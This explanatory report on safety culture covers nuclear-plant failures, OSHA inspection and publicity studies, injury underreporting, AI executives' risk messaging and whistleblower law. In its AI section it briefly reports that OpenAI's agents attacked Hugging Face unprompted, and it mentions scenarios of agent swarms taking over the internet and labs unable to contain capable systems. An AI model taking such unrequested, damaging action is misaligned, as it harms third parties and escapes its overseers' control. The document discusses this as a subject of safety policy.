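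The research on high-reliability organisations has a different weakness. Researchers mostly picked organisations already known for few accidents and described their habits, but some accident-prone organisations may have the same habits. An aircraft carrier also has far more spare staff than a chemical plant, so its habits may not transfer.

Hindsight affects the Davis-Besse case too. The task force knew about the hole before it read the logs, so every clogged filter looked like a sign of it. To judge how worrying a clogged filter should have been, the task force would need to know how often filters clogged at plants with sound vessel heads. The measured leak also stayed below the legal limit. But some of the evidence against the plant doesn't depend on hindsight. The inspectors were astonished in 2000, the engineer explained red acid in 2001, and the other reactors had cracked nozzles months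 before the discovery.

Constant concern also has drawbacks for the people who feel it. Fruhen and Flin (2016), in *‘Chronic unease’ for safety in senior managers*, interviewed 27 senior managers in the energy industry. The managers described chronic unease as good for safety, bad for the business and for themselves personally, and both good and bad for how their teams worked together. Only interviews support the claimed benefit to safety, so it is no better established than the harm. Encouragingly, flexible thinking came up more often than worry. If flexible thinking produces most of the safety benefit, a company could train managers to consider other explanations without choosing anxious people or making calm ones anxious.

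The consultancy Risktec's *Chronic unease* acknowledges that the attitude may raise needless concerns and slow decisions, but says this should be weighed against the cost of a major accident. That comparison is incomplete unless it includes how likely the accident is. Stopping to inspect is worth the cost if

chance of serious damage × cost of the accident > cost of inspecting

In the earlier example, an engineer who considers only one sign puts the chance of an accident at 0.3 per cent, so he should inspect only if the accident would cost more than about 330 times as much as the inspection. If he considers all five signs, he puts the chance at 20 per cent and should inspect if the accident would cost more than five times as much. Better use of the evidence can therefore justify an inspection without making anyone more anxious about each sign.

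False alarms can also harm people directly. Inspecting nozzles exposes workers to radiation, so the NRC decided in 1993 not to require anything more thorough than a visual inspection. But ignoring the leak at Davis-Besse also exposed workers, because cleaning the coolers became one of the jobs with the highest radiation dose. Frequent alarms can also dull attention. The plant's leak detectors went out of service hundreds of times between 1998 and 2002, and the staff came to treat this as routine, although the underlying leak was real.

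Fixed rules can prompt scrutiny even when no manager feels uneasy. The task force recommended that the NRC set leakage levels that would trigger progressively closer scrutiny, including when a leak was small but growing. In 2010, during an inspection the NRC had required, Davis-Besse staff again found cracked nozzles, before the cracks could lead to a repeat of 2002. But rules cover only the failures people anticipate, and people can misjudge even those. In 1993 the NRC and the industry had considered this kind of corrosion and decided that routine inspections would catch it in time.

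## Inspections, penalties and bad publicity in American workplaces

The fixed rules that the NRC task force wanted need inspectors with the power to enforce them. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects ordinary workplaces in 29 American states, and the other states run their own agencies. Inspectors can fine an employer for each violation they find.

The threat of a fine appears weak. *Regulation by Shaming*, a 2017 draft by the economist Matthew Johnson, reports that federal and state inspectors made about 75,000 visits in 2016 and had some 8 million workplaces to cover. At that rate, an average workplace would be inspected about once every 107 years. If each visit ended in a $40,000 fine, the expected cost would be about $375 a year, which is less than a guardrail may cost. Dangerous workplaces are inspected more often, but an employer who considered only the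 fine might still decide to risk it.

### Inspections by lottery

Inspectors often visit after an accident or a complaint, so inspected workplaces tend to have more injuries than others. Injuries usually fall after a sudden spike, whether or not an inspector comes. Both patterns make ordinary comparisons misleading, and several older studies found no effect of inspections.

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency picked some workplaces in dangerous industries at random to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency had not picked. After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.4 per cent relative to the comparison workplaces, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent. Both estimates are imprecise. The published margins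 appear to be on a logarithmic scale. If so, they correspond to falls of about 2 to 16 per cent in injuries and 8 to 40 per cent in costs.

Levine and colleagues counted claims for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays for injuries at work, instead of using the injury logs that OSHA requires. Levine explained why in testimony to Congress (2012). Inspectors often find gaps in the logs and order the company to fill them, so an inspection can appear to cause injuries. In the late 1980s, OSHA fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping, and reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants more than doubled. Fear of punishment seems to have increased reporting in that case, because OSHA was punishing companies for leaving injuries out.

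Inspections reduced the cost of injury claims more than the number of claims. This is evidence against the possibility that firms discouraged claims rather than prevented injuries, because minor injuries are the easiest to hide and concealment should have reduced the number more than the cost. The reduction also lasted for at least five years. It saved the average firm, which had 34 employees, about $6,600 a year in compensation costs.

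The inspections had no detectable effect on jobs, sales or company survival. However, the margin of error for sales runs from a fall of 8.4 per cent to a rise of 8.8 per cent, so there could have been a moderate cost that the study did not detect.

Firms were selected for inspection at random, but the researchers had no list of the firms that were eligible and not selected. They instead matched each inspected firm with another of similar size in the same industry and region. Because this comparison group was not random, the US Department of Labor's review of the study rates its evidence as "moderate". The two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, which makes a large hidden difference between them less likely.

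A larger federal study, which selected workplaces for inspection truly at random, found a smaller effect. It covered 13,251 workplaces, most with two to four times the average injury rate. According to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, those that OSHA selected between 2001 and 2010 had 3 per cent fewer injuries that kept someone off work than the others, over the year of selection and the next three. The result narrowly missed statistical significance. The comparison was also less clear because OSHA never inspected about a fifth of the selected workplaces and inspected about a quarter of the others within three years.

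Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, give a higher estimate of 9 per cent, or 2.4 serious injuries prevented per inspection over five years. The 3 per cent figure is a more trustworthy test of whether inspections work, because the researchers registered that analysis in advance. It probably understates the effect of a single inspection, because so many workplaces were in the wrong group for the comparison.

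These studies don't separate the effect of fear from that of information. An inspector may point out a hazard that the owner had missed, and Levine lists such information, along with greater awareness of safety, among the possible reasons for the improvement. Johnson's draft cites a study of environmental inspections that helps to separate fear from advice. Inspections that ended in a fine reduced violations across the state, while inspections without a fine had no detectable effect. If advice had been the main cause, the fine should have mattered less.

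### Press releases about offenders

In January 2009 OSHA inspected a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia. On 16 April it fined the plant $73,275 and issued a press release that listed the violations and suggested that the plant had not made safety part of its culture. *The Gainesville Times* ran the story the same day.

The next month OSHA's headquarters told all its regional offices to issue such releases whenever penalties reached $40,000 in seven regions or $45,000 in the other three. Johnson used these cut-offs to measure the publicity's effect, a method economists call a regression discontinuity design. Suppose two factories in a region with the $40,000 cut-off are fined $39,000 and $41,000. Their safety records are probably much alike, but OSHA would normally issue a press release only about the factory with the larger fine. If other workplaces near that factory then improve more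 than those near the other, the publicity is the likely reason.

OSHA did not announce the cut-off, so companies had no reason to bargain for a fine just below it. An inspector might still have raised a fine above the cut-off for an employer he thought deserved it. That would matter less here than in most studies, because Johnson measured what happened at other companies.

After a press release, inspectors found 73 per cent fewer violations at workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometres. Earlier research attributes a smaller improvement, 28 to 48 per cent, to inspecting a workplace directly. Inspections triggered by a death or another very serious accident also became less common nearby. Such accidents are hard to hide, so employers probably improved more than their paperwork.

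According to *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020), the source of the best-known figure, OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release does. The paper's 2017 draft put the number at "at least 40", so the figure depends heavily on the method of calculation. Much may depend on how far the effect reaches. In slides from 2022, Johnson reports that workplaces up to 50 km away improved 75 per cent as much as if OSHA had inspected each one. If the same calculation produced the 210, it covers about 280 workplaces (210 ÷ 0.75), so a modest error in the average effect would become a large error in the total.

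The neighbouring workplaces in Johnson's study had received no visit or advice about their own premises, so the study is better evidence that threats work than the inspection studies are. But employers may not have been responding mainly to the threat from OSHA. Workplaces improved substantially where unions were strong, even if they had no union themselves, and did not improve where unions were weak. Johnson concludes that employers feared their own workers, who could use the news to demand safer conditions or higher pay. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) adds that the effect was stronger when local news outlets covered the press release. Places with strong unions may differ in other ways, such as their industries or politics, so Johnson's explanation is plausible but unproven. It would also explain why employers responded even though the expected fines were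 only a few hundred dollars a year.

Publicity may be unfair to employers. The Georgia plant was in the newspaper on the day it was fined, before it could have contested the findings. Waiting for an appeal would protect employers who turn out to be innocent, but workers would go longer without knowing about a hazard.

### Why a threat can work on a company

These threats fall on the company, which decides whether to buy the guardrail. The company also knows how to fix violations like the Georgia plant's, which included missing guardrails and flexible cords in place of fixed wiring. In Witte's terms, such an employer has high efficacy. An inspector can also check whether the guardrail is there without relying on anyone to admit a violation.

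None of this applies to honest errors such as the nurse's mistake with the vial. But fining a company for leaving off a guardrail is compatible with a just culture, since leaving it off is usually a choice. Inspections will probably do less where safety depends on what workers do when no inspector is there, because an inspector can see that a drain line has a pressure gauge but not whether the operator reads it on a night shift.

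### When the pressure reaches the injured worker

A company can reduce its recorded injuries by making work safer or by making workers afraid to report injuries. In 2008, the psychologist Tahira Probst and her colleagues studied underreporting among construction companies. They found that companies with a poor safety climate left 81 per cent of eligible injuries unreported, compared with 47 per cent in companies with a good one, according to the summary in *Why Workers Hesitate to Report Their Work-Related Musculoskeletal Symptoms*.

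A client who chose a contractor by its injury record could therefore mistake underreporting for safety, as could a hospital director who trusted the error counts in Edmondson's study. The records weren't reliable even at the companies with a good safety climate, which failed to record almost half their injuries.

Workers in a poor safety climate may keep quiet because they expect nobody to act, not only because they fear punishment. Evidence on individual workers addresses punishment more specifically. EHS Today's *Union Carpenters* reports a survey of 1,020 apprentice carpenters in which reporting of injuries was 50 per cent less prevalent where employers disciplined injured workers. More than 30 per cent of the apprentices said that injuries were rarely or almost never reported. In the US Army, where 49 per cent of injuries never reached medical staff, the most common reasons for not reporting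 included fear for one's career. These are all surveys, and a site that disciplines injured workers may also discourage reporting in other ways.

*Organizational safety climate*, a study of 1,238 employees in 33 organisations, found that how supervisors enforced safety predicted unreported accidents more consistently than the organisation's climate did. In *Underreporting of blood and body fluid exposures among nurses*, each standard-deviation improvement in safety climate was associated with 23 per cent less under-reporting, and in psychological safety with 13 per cent less. Practical obstacles can matter too, since nurses who were unsure of the reporting procedure were 56 per cent more likely to leave exposures unreported.

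A threat against the company can also protect the worker from this kind of pressure. In March 2026, according to OSHA's *News Releases* (2026), the Labor Department found that Union Pacific had wrongly dismissed an employee for reporting a work injury and seeking medical care. Derailments at the same railway had fallen steeply after its no-blame programme. One case is weak evidence about the whole company, but it shows that a successful programme doesn't remove the fear of retaliation everywhere.

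### Bonuses for injury-free months

Many employers reward crews for going a month or a year without a recorded injury. The bonus is positive in form, since nobody gets a warning or a fine, but it can still make workers afraid to report injuries. Suppose each member of a crew of ten will get $100 if the month ends without a recorded injury, and one of them sprains his wrist on the 29th. If he reports it, he loses $100 and his colleagues lose $900 between them. He may fear their anger more than he would have feared a reprimand from the foreman.

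A bonus for zero reported injuries rewards workers for hiding injuries as well as for working safely, and hiding them is often easier. Fifty-eight per cent of the apprentice carpenters said their current site had either a safety incentive or some negative consequence for injuries. That figure combines rewards with punishments, and the 50 per cent difference in reporting applies to discipline, so the survey does not show how much harm bonuses do by themselves. But the incentive to hide injuries is clear enough to justify rewarding something else. A bonus for each hazard the crew reports and helps fix would not reward them for hiding injuries, though it might encourage some trivial reports.

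OSHA has its own reward scheme, the Voluntary Protection Programs, which recognises workplaces with good safety management. Members have injury rates far below their industry's average. But workplaces need a below-average rate to join and stay, so, as Levine told Congress, the comparison doesn't show that the programmes prevent injuries. He imagined 100 average firms adopting the programmes' methods, and supposed that the methods were useless. Two years later, some firms would have fewer injuries by luck. Only those could join, so the members would appear to have improved. The condition also gives a workplace close to losing its membership the same temptation as the crew with the sprained wrist.

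### Less enforcement since 2025

American enforcement has weakened since 2025. Inspectors made 29,229 visits between April and September 2024 and 20 per cent fewer in the same months of 2025, according to *February 25, 2026*, a digest of labour news (Johal, 2026). *Fewer OSHA Inspections Causing Alarm*, a note by the law firm Jones Walker on a letter from Democratic senators, reports that inspectors found 42 per cent fewer wilful violations. OSHA lost more than 180 inspectors in the year to September 2025, and its head, David Keeling, said he aimed to fill 180 vacancies. The agency's leaders describe their policy as a "balanced approach" that combines enforcement with help for businesses.

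Seyfarth Shaw's *Report From Day 1 Of The 2026 ABA OSH Law Conference* (2026) calls the data on the drop in enforcement "disputed" and says that some companies had noticed no slowdown. Speakers at the conference blamed the 2025 government shutdown for a backlog, but the shutdown began in October, so it can't explain a drop between April and September.

Fines have become lighter too. In July 2025 the US Department of Labor extended a 70 per cent reduction in fines, previously for firms with up to ten employees, to some larger ones. OSHA did not raise fines for inflation in 2026, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Hawaii OSHA Keeps Penalty Levels Unchanged for 2026* (2026).

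The amount of publicity has varied between administrations. Jordan Barab, a former OSHA official, cites an average of 13 enforcement releases a month in early 2009 and 44 in early 2016. *Safety+Health* magazine reports that the government dropped the 2009 policy in 2017 and that a 2020 memo further restricted releases about penalties. OSHA again issued many enforcement releases under President Biden. But its list for January 2025 to August 2026 contains only about 50 releases on citations or settlements for safety violations, or two to three a month. Even if the earlier counts used a broader definition, that is far below the 2016 rate. Over the same period, OSHA launched the OSHA Cares and Safety Champions programmes, and the Labor Department promoted self-audits.

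Injury records may be a poor guide to the effect of these changes. Occupational Health & Safety's *Inspector General Flags OSHA Data Gaps and Mine Emergency Readiness* (2026) describes an audit which found that an average of 59 per cent of establishments failed to file their required annual injury reports between 2016 and 2020. OSHA could not tell which employers had to file, so it could not effectively penalise those that didn't. Deaths and compensation claims would be better evidence. If Johnson is right about why publicity worked, the recent decline in press releases should do the most damage where unions are strong, because employers elsewhere had not responded to them.

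## Hope and warning in the messages of AI companies

OSHA's press releases embarrassed companies, but in the AI industry, company leaders often publish the warnings themselves. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has written long essays about diseases AI could cure and ways it could escape human control. Anthropic's engineers can also read these essays, and they can do more about an unsafe model than most of the public can.

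### Amodei's case for hope

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei explained why he usually talked about risks. He thought market forces would bring many of AI's benefits anyway, while people's choices could greatly change the risks. He also worried that an AI executive who praises AI sounds like a propagandist, or like a prophet leading his people to salvation.

But he had come to think that people need something to fight for as well as dangers to avoid. Fear is a motivator, he wrote, "but it's not enough: we need hope as well." He therefore described what could go right in medicine, poverty, government and work. In biology, for example, he thought AI could speed up the most important discoveries at least tenfold.

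The essay's vision, like the hopeful visions on AI safety forums, doesn't specify which tests an engineer should run. Anthropic similarly asks staff, in its published company values, to keep both the risks and the benefits of AI in view.

Amodei turned to the risks in *The Adolescence of Technology*, which he published in January 2026 to "jolt people awake". His rules for discussing them included admitting uncertainty and avoiding "doomerism", which he defined as treating disaster as inevitable or thinking about it in a quasi-religious way. He called the belief in inevitable doom "false and self-fulfilling". It could be self-fulfilling because it weakens people's sense of efficacy, since an engineer who is certain of disaster has no reason to run another test.

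He also blamed sensational warnings in 2023 and 2024 for a backlash that made AI risk a partisan subject. This claim is harder to establish, since commercial interests and competition with China could have turned politicians against regulation even without the warnings.

### Two warnings compared

By September 2026 Amodei was more alarmed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* he explained that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He proposed slowing the improvement of AI models so that safety work could keep up.

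Witte's model suggests four questions to ask of any warning. What is the harm, how likely is it, what can the reader do, and would that work? Amodei's two warnings answer them differently:

| Question | *The Adolescence of Technology*, January 2026 | *We Must Pace the Frontier*, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What harm? | AI systems that turn on people, terrorism, seizures of power, mass unemployment and social upheaval | A swarm of AI agents that takes over the internet and does perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, with worse to follow |
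| How likely? | Uncertain, but "our odds are good" if people act carefully | Possible within 6 to 12 months |
| What can the reader do? | Companies can take precautions voluntarily, and others can argue for limited rules while evidence accumulates | Companies can let in outside evaluators and agree on limits, and governments can support and negotiate them |
| Would it work? | Probably, though regulations often backfire | An extra year or two could "greatly reduce the risk", but some of the steps may be very hard to achieve |

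Both essays raise concerns and propose a way forward. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the January essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. The September essay is closer to the plant manager's fourth memo, because the harm is specific and near, and because Anthropic had already committed to one of the steps, giving outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, employee-level access. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), the evaluators would get desks, badges and company computers, and could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information, but could not remove findings just because they were unfavourable.

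The head of a rival company is the reader best able to act on the essay, and could invite evaluators in next week. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* lists what Amodei wants companies to do with the extra time, including alignment (getting models to do what their makers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside them) and testing. Engineers can do this work, but usually only executives can give them the time.

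The plan's main weakness is that it may not work. The evaluators can check what Anthropic does, but as Infobae points out, letting others watch is not the same as slowing down, which depends on other companies and governments. Amodei called a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself barely possible. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the leaders of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the proposal, but that President Trump rejected a slowdown and Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook".

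In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei wrote that embedded evaluators had begun work with Anthropic, that a White House accord with AI companies recommended similar steps, and that the US government had moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. He proposed principles for legislation, including compulsory risk assessments and limits on self-improving AI, and said Anthropic had taken first steps towards following them voluntarily.

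The November essay also gives individual engineers a small, easy action and a reason to think it works. Amodei asks new recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. But the evidence is Amodei's own impression, and the action requires taking a job at his company.

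### Shorter messages from OpenAI, Google and Meta

Other leaders' public remarks have mostly been shorter and less specific. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said companies might have to pace AI development so that society has time "to harden around these new capability levels". *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports this remark and a proposal from Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, for an international standards body. Hassabis's proposal gives governments something more definite to build than Altman's expression of concern and general direction.

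An engineer who read only Google's response to a letter from AI company employees that summer would not learn what to worry about or what to do. The company told Metz and Ghaffary that it was "committed to developing AI safely and securely to benefit society" (*More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*). Meta declined to comment to Gold. Statements to reporters are usually shorter than essays, so these examples don't show that Google or Meta tells its own staff less.

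### The employees' letter

Employees of AI companies published the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed what its models had done. It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and more than 1,200 by the next day. The signers wrote that AI could help create "a dramatically better future", but that progress might outrun people's ability to understand and control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research.

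Their letter expresses hope and concern, proposes a way forward, and explains why the US government should be involved. Each company is under pressure not to slow down alone, so an engineer who persuades only her own employer to slow down may just give a rival the lead. Shantanu Jain of OpenAI made this argument in a comment reported in The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI*. Another signer, the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, wanted companies to start designing tools for pacing AI voluntarily, before the government got involved.

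The signers asked only for the ability to slow AI down, though news reports described the letter as a call to do so. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, considers this distinction one of the letter's strengths, because people could sign it without agreeing on how bad the danger is or whether to act yet. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and "slightly vague" for the same reason. Vague wording attracts more signers but makes it harder to tell what each of them would support.

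thezvi also concludes that many employees are "terrified". Some may be, but a signature shows concern, not necessarily fear. Dawn Song, a research executive at Meta, explained her support by calling preparation before a crisis "the prudent path", which sounds more like concern than terror.

The letter is good evidence that many AI workers are engaged with the risk, but it doesn't show why. They could have been responding to essays like Amodei's, to the attack on Hugging Face, or to what they saw at work every day. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed too, which may have persuaded some people that signing was safe, or even expected. Signing also takes only a minute, and in the 63-country climate experiment, the messages that increased support for a cause did not get people to work harder for it. The number of signatures therefore doesn't show how much extra safety testing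 gets done.

### A resignation with a warning

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused the industry of gambling with people's lives. Infobae argues that Amodei's essay, published soon afterwards, repeated Coxon's account of the problem and differed only in the solution. If so, both men saw similar dangers, but Coxon responded by leaving the company, while Amodei stayed in charge and asked everyone to slow down.

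It isn't obvious which response does more for safety. Alberto credits Coxon's resignation with bringing worries about AI into the mainstream. But when a worried researcher leaves, the company loses someone who might have questioned the next launch. In Witte's terms, a public resignation can be an attempt to control the danger, while a quiet one may be a way to escape the fear. Outsiders rarely hear about quiet resignations, so public ones are a poor guide to how warnings affect staff as a whole. Worried staff who stay may need better ways to raise concerns without risking their jobs.

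### Who gains from a warning?

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, suspects that many warnings serve the people who issue them. In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, he lists several incentives. Companies can use fear to get governments to burden their competitors, particularly those that release models for anyone to download and modify. They can also attract investors by suggesting that a technology powerful enough to destroy the world must be worth a lot. A company that calls its rivals' products dangerous can present itself as the saviour. Ng adds that people who get attention for a mild warning may make stronger ones, and then feel obliged to stay consistent.

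Quartz wrote that Amodei's January essay also read as "a positioning statement", and Alberto notes that some people saw the September one as marketing before Anthropic sold shares to the public. Infobae, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that the company was seeking a $2 trillion valuation.

These incentives are real, but they don't show that the warnings are false. Ng accepts that motives are hard to guess and says he prefers to debate policies on their merits. Executives also have a commercial interest in hopeful messages, since promises of cures attract investors too. Amodei made this point in 2024 when he worried about sounding like a propagandist, and in September 2026 he told CBS News that the industry had "lied" about the risks for too long (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026).

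Amodei's growing alarm fits both Ng's theory of escalation and a change in the evidence. In January he wrote that drastic action should wait for stronger evidence of concrete danger. In a policy essay in June, he called the risks "undeniable" and cited the hacking abilities of Anthropic's own model. The attack on Hugging Face followed in July. One way to distinguish the two explanations would be to see whether his warnings soften if the evidence of danger weakens.

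The argument about competitors is easier to check, one rule at a time. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* (2026), Amodei wrote in August 2026 that many people outside Silicon Valley see regulation as a limit on corporate power. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, responded that rich industry groups often get the government to write the rules they want. Both can be right about different rules. Requiring every developer to buy an expensive licence would protect Anthropic from small rivals much more than allowing evaluators to publish its failures, though a reputation for openness may also win customers.

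### What airlines stopped saying about safety

A different criticism is that warnings make people distrust the whole industry, including the company that issues them. In *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, Gioino (2026) writes that airlines learned to keep danger out of their advertising. By the 1930s, they had unwritten rules against showing mountains, night flights, large bodies of water or maintenance work, because any of these might make people think of a crash.

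Anthropic did the opposite in a television advertisement called "There's hope in hard questions". It showed a burning house, a crowd under facial recognition, someone sleeping on a street and rows of tombstones, while a voice asked whether AI can be trusted. Altman said he had thought it was satire. Despite the advertisement's hopeful title, the scenes Gioino describes contain a threat and nothing viewers can do about it. Messages with that combination did badly in the experiments on fear appeals.

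Gioino's wider argument is less convincing. She cites polls in which nearly half of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, and more than three-quarters of Americans trusted it only rarely or sometimes. These figures show distrust but not its cause. Amodei blames a general "crisis of trust" in companies and governments, and the industry's failure so far to deliver the benefits it has promised. Surveys described in Diario TI's *Dario Amodei admite que la industria de la IA aún no cumple* partly fit his explanation. About six in ten Americans had little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly, but 67 per cent had as little confidence in the government to regulate it, even though the government had not run frightening advertisements about AI. In a YouGov survey of 51,993 people for Anthropic, the most common worry was losing jobs, at 64 per cent. But Amodei has warned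 about job losses too, so the survey can't show how far his warnings influenced that worry.

One weak part of his defence is his claim to critics in August 2026 that his messages had been "about equally balanced between risks and benefits". In a 2024 essay, he had explained why he and Anthropic had not talked much about the benefits and would probably go on talking a lot about the risks. He may have changed his habits since, but the essay suggests that the critics' complaint had some basis.

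The airline comparison also concerns selling tickets rather than flying safely. Airlines keep crashes out of their advertisements, but their pilots report near-collisions to NASA and investigators study them in detail. Gioino's own example of Pan Am is a case of misplaced reassurance. In the 1980s the airline insisted that it was safe while threats against its flights mounted, and in 1988 a bomb destroyed one over Lockerbie, killing 270 people. An AI company could reasonably remove the tombstones from its advertising, but it would be dangerous for its engineers to stop discussing deadly risks.

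Whether public distrust is a failure depends on what the warnings are for. Distrust is bad for sales, and the investor Gavin Baker blames Amodei's warnings for helping turn Americans against data centres. But people who distrust AI companies may also support the outside checks that Amodei wants.

### Treating AI as inevitable

In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) examined how three major chatbot developers write about safety, using 75 of the companies' documents. They found that the companies described risk as urgent and wide-ranging, and spread responsibility for it across companies, users and governments without making clear who would be accountable. De, Lima and Zou argued that this makes the companies look like responsible stewards and limits outside oversight. They also criticised executives for making AI's future seem "natural and unavoidable", and quoted Google's chief executive,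 Sundar Pichai, who called AI more profound than electricity or fire.

In a 2024 essay, Amodei also wrote that the basic development of AI "seems inevitable", and in an essay from January 2026 he called the dangerous period ahead a "rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". An engineer who accepts this has little reason to refuse to build a powerful model, because they would expect someone else to build it anyway.

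In reply, Amodei distinguishes the arrival of AI from the harm it does. In his November essay, he argues that the risk of disaster depends on how developers train, test and restrain their models, and is not fixed like the odds in a roll of dice. He thinks that stopping altogether is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely.

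This answers the charge of fatalism better than the charge about power. Amodei's essays describe ways to make AI safer and to slow it down, but no way to decide against it. People who want that option will find the essays discouraging, however hopeful they sound. Evaluators who can publish bad news would partly answer the criticism about oversight, provided the company can't choose only friendly ones. De and colleagues interpret what companies write, so their study can't show whether readers feel powerless after reading it.

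### How to test the messages on engineers

The letter, the resignation and Amodei's stories about recruits lack a comparison group, so none of them shows how such messages affect engineers' motivation, stress or safety work. People who already worry about AI may choose to work at Anthropic, so its staff could seem persuaded by the essays even if they weren't. The messages could also do harm that signatures don't show. Senior managers in the energy industry said that chronic unease was bad for them, and engineers who read that disaster may be a year away could burn out or stop listening.

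An AI company could find out with an experiment. It would randomly give some teams a warning and others a hopeful vision, each with or without a concrete step, such as a procedure for requesting more tests before a launch. Other teams would get no message. The company should assign whole teams rather than individuals, because colleagues talk to each other, and it would need many teams to avoid the weakness of the trial in 23 coal mines.

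Over the following months, the company would survey the teams about stress and count the extra tests they ran and the faults they reported. To tell whether a rise in reports came from greater candour or from more faults, the experimenters could plant a known number of harmless flaws in test versions of the models, then count how many each team found and reported.

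## Raising safety concerns inside AI companies

An engineer who finds a planted flaw can report it easily, because no colleague made the mistake and no launch depends on it. Reporting a real fault may delay a launch, embarrass a manager or reveal something the company wants to keep secret. Until 2024, people leaving one AI company also risked losing money they had already earned if they criticised the company.

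### Exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter

OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused, expecting to lose about $1.7 million. When journalists revealed the terms in May 2024, Sam Altman apologised and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company then released most former employees from the promise. But employees deciding whether to sign could not have known that OpenAI would never carry out the threat.

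Some current staff worried instead about losing influence inside their companies. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2024) covers a report commissioned by the US State Department, which drew on conversations with more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. Some of these employees spoke privately about their own companies. One called their lab's approach to safety lax, and another doubted that their lab could contain a highly capable system. According to Jeremie Harris, who co-wrote the report, many thought that if they went public they would lose their influence over later decisions. Someone who cares about safety may therefore stay quiet to remain useful. These accounts are anonymous and second-hand, so they don't show how common the worry was.

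In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks of AI were legal. They asked companies to make four commitments:

1. Don't use agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and don't punish such criticism by withholding vested equity.
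2. Set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. Let staff discuss risks openly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Don't retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The fourth request is the hardest for a company to accept. An employee might misjudge the danger or publish a design that helps a rival, and the letter didn't specify when a channel has "failed". But without this request, a company could set up a good hotline and ignore every report it received. All four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously, which suggests they thought signing was risky. Two years later, more than a thousand employees signed the letter on pacing AI, but they were asking the government to act and didn't accuse their own employers of anything.

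### What companies and the law now promise

In October 2024 OpenAI published its policy for raising concerns, which includes a hotline. The same month, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of its main safety policy and said it would not use non-disparagement terms that could discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. A company can rewrite promises like these, so staff have more reason to rely on legal protection.

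California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its whistleblower rules protect employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents:

- The developer may not punish such an employee for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. It may not use a contract or policy to prevent the report either.
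- The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the report, and must make it to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem.
- The developer must tell these employees about their rights.
- A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal channel. It must update the person who made the report every month, and inform its officers and directors about reports at least every quarter.
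- If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the developer has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons.

Under these rules, a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a specified kind. An engineer who works only on making training faster may have no protection. The rules also don't protect a safety researcher who takes her concern to a journalist or an outside research group. Other laws may protect both employees, but they would need a lawyer to find out.

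Companies can voluntarily sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, but Meta refused. In the safety and security chapter, signatories commit to "promote a healthy risk culture" and to take appropriate measures so that the people responsible for systemic risks (the large-scale risks of the most capable models) approach them in a reasoned and balanced way.

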